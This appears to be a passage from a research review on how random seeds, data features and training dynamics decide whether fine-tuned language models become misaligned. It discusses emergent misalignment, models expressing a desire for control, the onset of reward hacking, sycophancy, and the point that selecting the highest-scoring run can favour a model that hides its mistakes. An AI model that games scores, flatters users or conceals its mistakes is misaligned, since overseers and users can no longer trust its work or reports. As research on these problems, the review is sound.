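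Wang and colleagues, who explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas, also found that copies of a model misbehaved differently depending on the dataset. Copies trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on incorrect advice more often gave users harmful suggestions. Copies trained on obviously incorrect advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than those trained on subtly incorrect advice, and a feature linked to sarcasm in fiction was more active in the copies trained on obvious errors. This suggests that the training can produce several bad characters rather than one. But Wang and colleagues used only one seed per dataset when comparing that feature with satirical answers, so some of the apparent differences between datasets could come from the seeds.

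#### Damage to the characters themselves

Harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play any character consistently. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had four large models answer a moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters. Each character answered each of the 30 questions ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's share of extreme answers (0 or 5) rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code.

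The characters also became less consistent. A score for how well repeated answers agreed fell by 75% on average across the four models. The score is the inverse of the typical spread between repetitions, so the spread roughly quadrupled. In GPT-4o, 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question produced answers at least four points apart, compared with none before fine-tuning.

Much of this change is a side effect of fine-tuning in general. After training on secure code, the consistency score fell by 60%, which corresponds to a spread about 2.5 times as wide, and GPT-4o gave extreme answers 48% of the time. But harmful training did more damage in every model. Costa and Vicente ruled out some simpler explanations, such as a loss of general knowledge. They say the damage may accompany a shift towards a darker character, so their results don't refute the persona account. The results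 do make it less likely, though, that every misaligned copy is a clean example of one stable persona.

This kind of damage also makes dispositions harder to count, because less consistent answers add sampling noise. Copies might vary in how badly their characters have deteriorated, which would produce a continuous range instead of a few distinct kinds.

#### Superficial features of the data

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., July 2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first phase produced misalignment, as expected, but as few as 40 safe examples largely reversed it. The model then stayed aligned even when it was trained on risky advice again.

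The length of the answers caused that result, which had looked like a stable disposition. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the third phase produced misalignment again. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that a sudden turn in the adapter's weights coincides with the onset of misalignment.

Rao and colleagues conclude that both misalignment and its reversal depend on superficial features of the data. Their experiment supports the claim about reversal better than the claim about misalignment. They adjusted the length of the safe answers, so the result mainly concerns how quickly and permanently misalignment goes away. The initial misalignment appeared with or without this adjustment.

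Other results raise doubts about the initial effect. Zhang and colleagues built two training sets from a chemistry forum, one with the most popular answer to each question and one with the least popular. The unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but the popular ones also caused some. Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material, and found the opposite of the original pattern. The share of misaligned answers was 1.8% to 5.2% after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version. These rates are low and the model was much smaller than GPT-4o, so they don't overturn the original result, but they show that apparent intent does not always determine the outcome.

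Superficial features of the training data could also mislead someone who compares seeds. Copies trained on the same dataset with different seeds are all trained on answers of the same length and style. If those features cause part of the change in behaviour, the copies could behave very similarly without having acquired any particular character.

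## When during training the outcome is fixed

A different seed leads to a different disposition only if training preserves or enlarges the small difference the seed introduces. Training can also erase that difference, as in the matrix-tensor model, where gradient flow reaches the same solution from practically every random start. A developer's ability to predict a run's outcome from a partial run, or still change it, depends on how early the outcome becomes fixed.

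### How a small difference grows

Learning one feature early can weaken the training signal for learning another. The usual loss for an example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to that answer's raw score has magnitude 1 − p, so it falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once a model uses one feature to give the correct answer a high probability, that example contributes little to learning any other feature.

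*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for simplified networks that sort inputs into two classes. When training couples two features, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. In one experiment, a small network separated two groups of points. When a tiny shift in the points made it possible to divide the groups with a straight line, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Longer training and a different optimiser did not change this.

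If one feature is clearly stronger, this mechanism makes copies more alike, because every seed leads to that feature. Seeds should matter more when two features are about equally easy to learn, because a small early lead can then decide between them.

According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), when a training prompt already elicits an unwanted trait, a language model is under less pressure to express that trait in general. The model may then show the trait only in contexts that elicit it. Training with such prompts can have side effects. One prompt meant to stop models from learning to answer in Spanish also changed how strongly they learned to write in capitals, for unclear reasons.

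A run can also be close to a boundary between two outcomes. Suppose that an agent takes a bad action with probability q, and that this action earns nothing while the alternatives earn a reward r. Reinforcement learning then pushes the action's probability down with an average strength of rq(1 − q). *Gradient Coupling* (2025) adds a constant upward push c, which arises when the bad action resembles good ones that training is reinforcing. The bad action becomes more likely whenever

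c > rq(1 − q).

If c = 0.16r, for example, the two pushes balance at q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. A run that starts below 0.8 moves towards 0.2, and a run that starts above 0.8 moves towards 1. Copies that start at 0.79 and 0.81 therefore end with opposite habits, while copies that start at 0.3 and 0.7 end with the same one. In real training, c shrinks as the good actions approach certainty, so some runs could still recover.

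Reinforcement learning adds another source of growth because the model's behaviour determines its future training data. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa et al., 2019) shows that this can make agents learn one thing at a time, with long plateaus in between, even when learning several things at once would be better.

Chance matters most for behaviours that are rare at first. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is a reward hack, meaning that it exploits a flaw in the scoring, and each training step samples 64 attempts. The first hack then appears after about 16 steps on average, but about 5% of runs go more than 46 steps without one. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts hack. It reports that the initial frequency of hacking helps predict the onset, but that training dynamics also matter.

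The most common behaviour at the start of training does not always become dominant. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), a small model at first wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of one pretraining dataset and 28% in the style of another. Reinforcement learning made the second style dominant within one pass through the data. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first dataset in pretraining, the initial shares stayed similar, but the first style became dominant, even though the second was more accurate at the start. The two runs used different base models rather than different seeds, but measuring the models' initial styles would not have predicted their different outcomes.

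### Changing a single weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how long a training run stays sensitive to small changes. They copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both to the end on the same data in the same order. Any difference between the final networks therefore came from that one change.

For a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a loss barrier between the final networks. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training produced a much smaller barrier. By the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

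The name "butterfly effect" comes from the study of chaotic systems, where small differences grow exponentially. Neither the distance between the networks nor the barrier grew exponentially in these experiments, and the researchers do not know what causes the growth. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training less sensitive, but combining them did not remove the effect.

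Fine-tuning was far more stable than training from scratch, though early changes still mattered more than late ones. Longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. On two language tasks, Kwok and colleagues found the largest barriers when they fine-tuned BERT from its final checkpoint, at 2 million steps, rather than from checkpoints at 20,000 or 200,000 steps. The same could happen when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on mathematics problems. This counts against Kirk's argument that longer pretraining makes fine-tuned copies more uniform.

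These experiments show when weights diverge. Dispositions may diverge at a different time, even though the central BERT copies in Juneja and colleagues' study stayed in their basins, and those basins predicted some of the copies' behaviour.

Agreement between models can also rise and fall during training. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of language models with different pretraining seeds first became sharply more alike, then sharply less alike, then slowly more alike again. In this last phase, larger models converged faster and the smallest did not converge at all. A comparison made early in pretraining could therefore greatly overstate how similar the finished models will be.

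### Maps of training runs

Researchers can compare many training runs to look for the points where they diverge. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 40 seeds per task and recorded 14 statistics at each checkpoint, such as the size and spread of the weights. They analyzed these statistics with a hidden Markov model, which describes each run as a sequence of moves between a few unobserved states. The fitted model assigned every checkpoint to a state, which gave a map of the routes the runs took.

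| Task | Routes across 40 seeds | Variance in learning time explained by the states visited |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainders | Several | 98% |
| The same, with a more stable set-up | One | 51% |
| Classifying photographs | One | 9% |
| The same, with a less stable set-up | Several | 91% |

When the routes forked, they forked near the start of training. In the less stable photograph experiment, runs on the fast route learned the task after about 3,500 steps on average, and runs on the slow route after about 7,300. Adding a normalisation layer and using smaller batches made the addition networks learn about 30 times faster and removed the forks, so the number of routes depended on the set-up as well as the task.

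These forks mostly concern how quickly a network learns, and networks that take different routes can end up behaving the same way. The percentages come from complete runs, so they do not measure how well the early part of a run predicts the rest.

Van der Wal and colleagues made the same kind of map for their 50 language-model pretraining runs. Nearly all runs of a given size followed the same route through its states. The only exceptions were the two 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes, which left that route long before their test scores fell. Among runs of that size, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in final scores.

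That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only ten runs and the two outliers produced much of the variance. Even if the scores were noise, a regression with five states and ten runs would explain about 44% of the variance on average. When the researchers used only the first part of each run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict reliably, so an outlier that is visible early in hindsight may not be predictable at that point.

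### Abilities that arrive at random times

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) examined when individual abilities appeared in the same Pythia models. One test gave a model the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and checked whether it predicted 9 next. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters eventually did, but at different points in training. Some smaller models never did.

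The probability of the correct answer usually stayed low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. At the same time, several attention heads acquired useful patterns. For example, one began attending to the previous number and another to the earlier copy of the sequence.

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before it and replaced only the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the main obstacle was finding the right pattern. In an artificial task with a known correct pattern, biasing the network towards that pattern let it learn almost immediately.

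Random timing could also explain the two groups of models that Zhao and colleagues found. All the runs might eventually reach the same disposition, but some had not reached it when training stopped. If each run acquires an ability at a random time, stopping all runs at the same step divides them into those that have it and those that don't. For example, if the chance of acquiring the ability is the same at every step and the average wait is 100,000 steps, about 76% of runs would have it after 143,000 steps and 95% after 300,000.

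The evidence comes from pretraining and covers elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The main tests used a single prompt per ability. Fine-tuning might change a disposition just as suddenly, but these experiments did not test that.

### Two routes to the same setting

Researchers can also change the procedure partway through a run to see how much the earlier training still affects the model. These experiments show whether the effects of chance differences early in training could persist, though they don't measure how much the seed matters.

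Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past settings as well as its current ones. For example, a piece of iron can stay magnetised after the magnet is gone. The probability q of the bad action described earlier also shows hysteresis. The downward push on q is rq(1 − q), which never exceeds 0.25r. If c rises from 0.16r to 0.30r, the downward push can no longer match it, and q climbs towards 1. Returning c to 0.16r does not bring q back down, because q is now above 0.8, where the downward push is less than 0.16r. If c had stayed at 0.16r, q would have remained near 0.2.

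In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) looked for hysteresis in direct preference optimisation. The loss for one pair of better and worse answers is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ converts log-odds into a probability, Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer, and β is a setting the developer chooses. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure, although in the method's usual derivation it means a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model.

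One route was 200 steps of training at β = 0.01 on Mistral-7B, an open language model. The other was 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 steps at β = 0.01. Each score compares the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, and is positive when the model favours the correct one. Each average covers five seeds.

| Capability | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
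| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The second route gave worse results on average for all three capabilities, but the evidence is weak. After a standard correction for three comparisons, none of the p-values stays below 0.05. For logic, a test that makes fewer assumptions gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest it can produce with five pairs. The logic score is also based on only three questions.

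A bigger problem is that the second route had twice as many training steps. Pollanen says this makes the loss of capability more striking, but the extra training may have caused the loss. A run of 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the two explanations. Without that run, the experiment shows that the two routes led to different results, but not that the earlier value of β caused the difference.

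The same study reports that Mistral's logic score turned positive in a narrow band of β values around 0.01. Near the edges of the band, the sign depended on the seed. This looks like a boundary where a run can go either way, but the positive scores in the main sweep were only 0.04 to 0.16, and the standard deviation across five seeds at β = 0.006 was about 0.13. Noise could therefore account for much of the band.

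### Reinforcing an existing tendency

Consistency training makes a model's answers more consistent, for example by training it on answers that it gives to several versions of a question. The simplest case is a majority vote. If a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers, the majority of three independent answers will be flattering 64.8% of the time. If training on those majorities makes this the new rate, three rounds would raise it to about 80%, while a model that started at 40% would fall to about 20%.

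In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven more elaborate methods on models they had first fine-tuned to misbehave. They ran 160 to 175 trials for each kind of misbehaviour, with five seeds for all but the largest models.

| Misbehaviour | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
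| Reliance on misleading cues | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes) | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across prompts and weakens behaviour that varies. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacks took many forms. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy.

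A control experiment suggests that more than one mechanism is involved. Training a model on one of its own answers per prompt, with no selection, also reduced reward hacking in most runs but did not increase sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy therefore seems to come from how the methods select or revise answers. It occurred mainly in base models, and Llama models that were already instruction-tuned showed almost no change on average.

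"Entrench" may be too strong a word for these results. The researchers measured misbehaviour immediately after consistency training, so they showed that sycophancy became more common but not that it became harder to remove.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested what remains after a behaviour has gone. They fine-tuned models to be safe, reversed this with unsafe examples, and repeated the safety training. To make the comparison fair, they began the last stage from checkpoints whose safety scores had returned to roughly their original level. The longer the first round of safety training had lasted, the faster the models became safe again.

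The effect also worked in the opposite direction. After benign training had corrected broadly misaligned models, a few steps on the harmful data made them misaligned again. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained models to write positive or negative film reviews. They used three seeds for each result and found the pattern in several models.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a formula in which the change in a model's alignment is proportional to

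a(1 − a) × (rebound + drive),

where a is the probability that an answer will turn out aligned, given its beginning. Drive is the pull of the training data and rebound is the model's resistance to it. The first factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a = 0.99, so the same pull moves an undecided model about 25 times as much. Earlier training leaves traces in the model's answers that strengthen the drive when similar data return. The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models this large, so the experiments support the formula only indirectly.

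### Choosing an outcome

If dispositions became fixed early, a developer could start many runs, test them after a short time and continue only the good ones. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest comparing a few seeds early to find out whether a set-up is stable. Predicting where a particular run will end is harder, as the Pythia runs showed, and an early test can't detect an ability that develops later. A developer could instead make several copies of a run that has passed a test and continue each with a different seed. The copies should share whatever was already fixed, so any disposition that differed between them would not yet have been fixed.

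A data order that works well with one set of initial weights will probably not work equally well with another, since order alone explained little of the variance in Dodge and colleagues' scores. Placing certain material last is a more promising way to control the outcome, though it changes the procedure. Lu and colleagues preserved more refusals this way, at least after a short pretraining.

The most direct method is to select among finished runs. If 30% of runs produce the desired disposition, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will have it. The developer then needs a test to identify such a run, and part of the best run's score may be luck, as with Jordan's image classifiers.

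Choosing the highest-scoring run can also favour models that misbehave. Africa and Mani proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increases misbehaviour if higher scores tend to go with misbehaviour, and the same reasoning applies to choosing among runs. Suppose 5% of runs produce a model that hides its mistakes, and hiding them raises its average test score by two standard deviations. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 20 runs will choose such a model about 42% of the time.

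Pollanen's experiments with LLaMA-2-7B may be an example. The values of β that best separated preferred answers from rejected ones tended to give the worst logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91 across 13 values, so anyone who chose β by that separation would have ended up with a poor logic score.

Even a test that measures the right behaviour can miss the effects of a model's training history. Huang and colleagues matched models on safety scores, and differences between them appeared only after further training. Developers who expect customers to fine-tune a model could add a short round of harmful fine-tuning to their tests and record how quickly each candidate changes.
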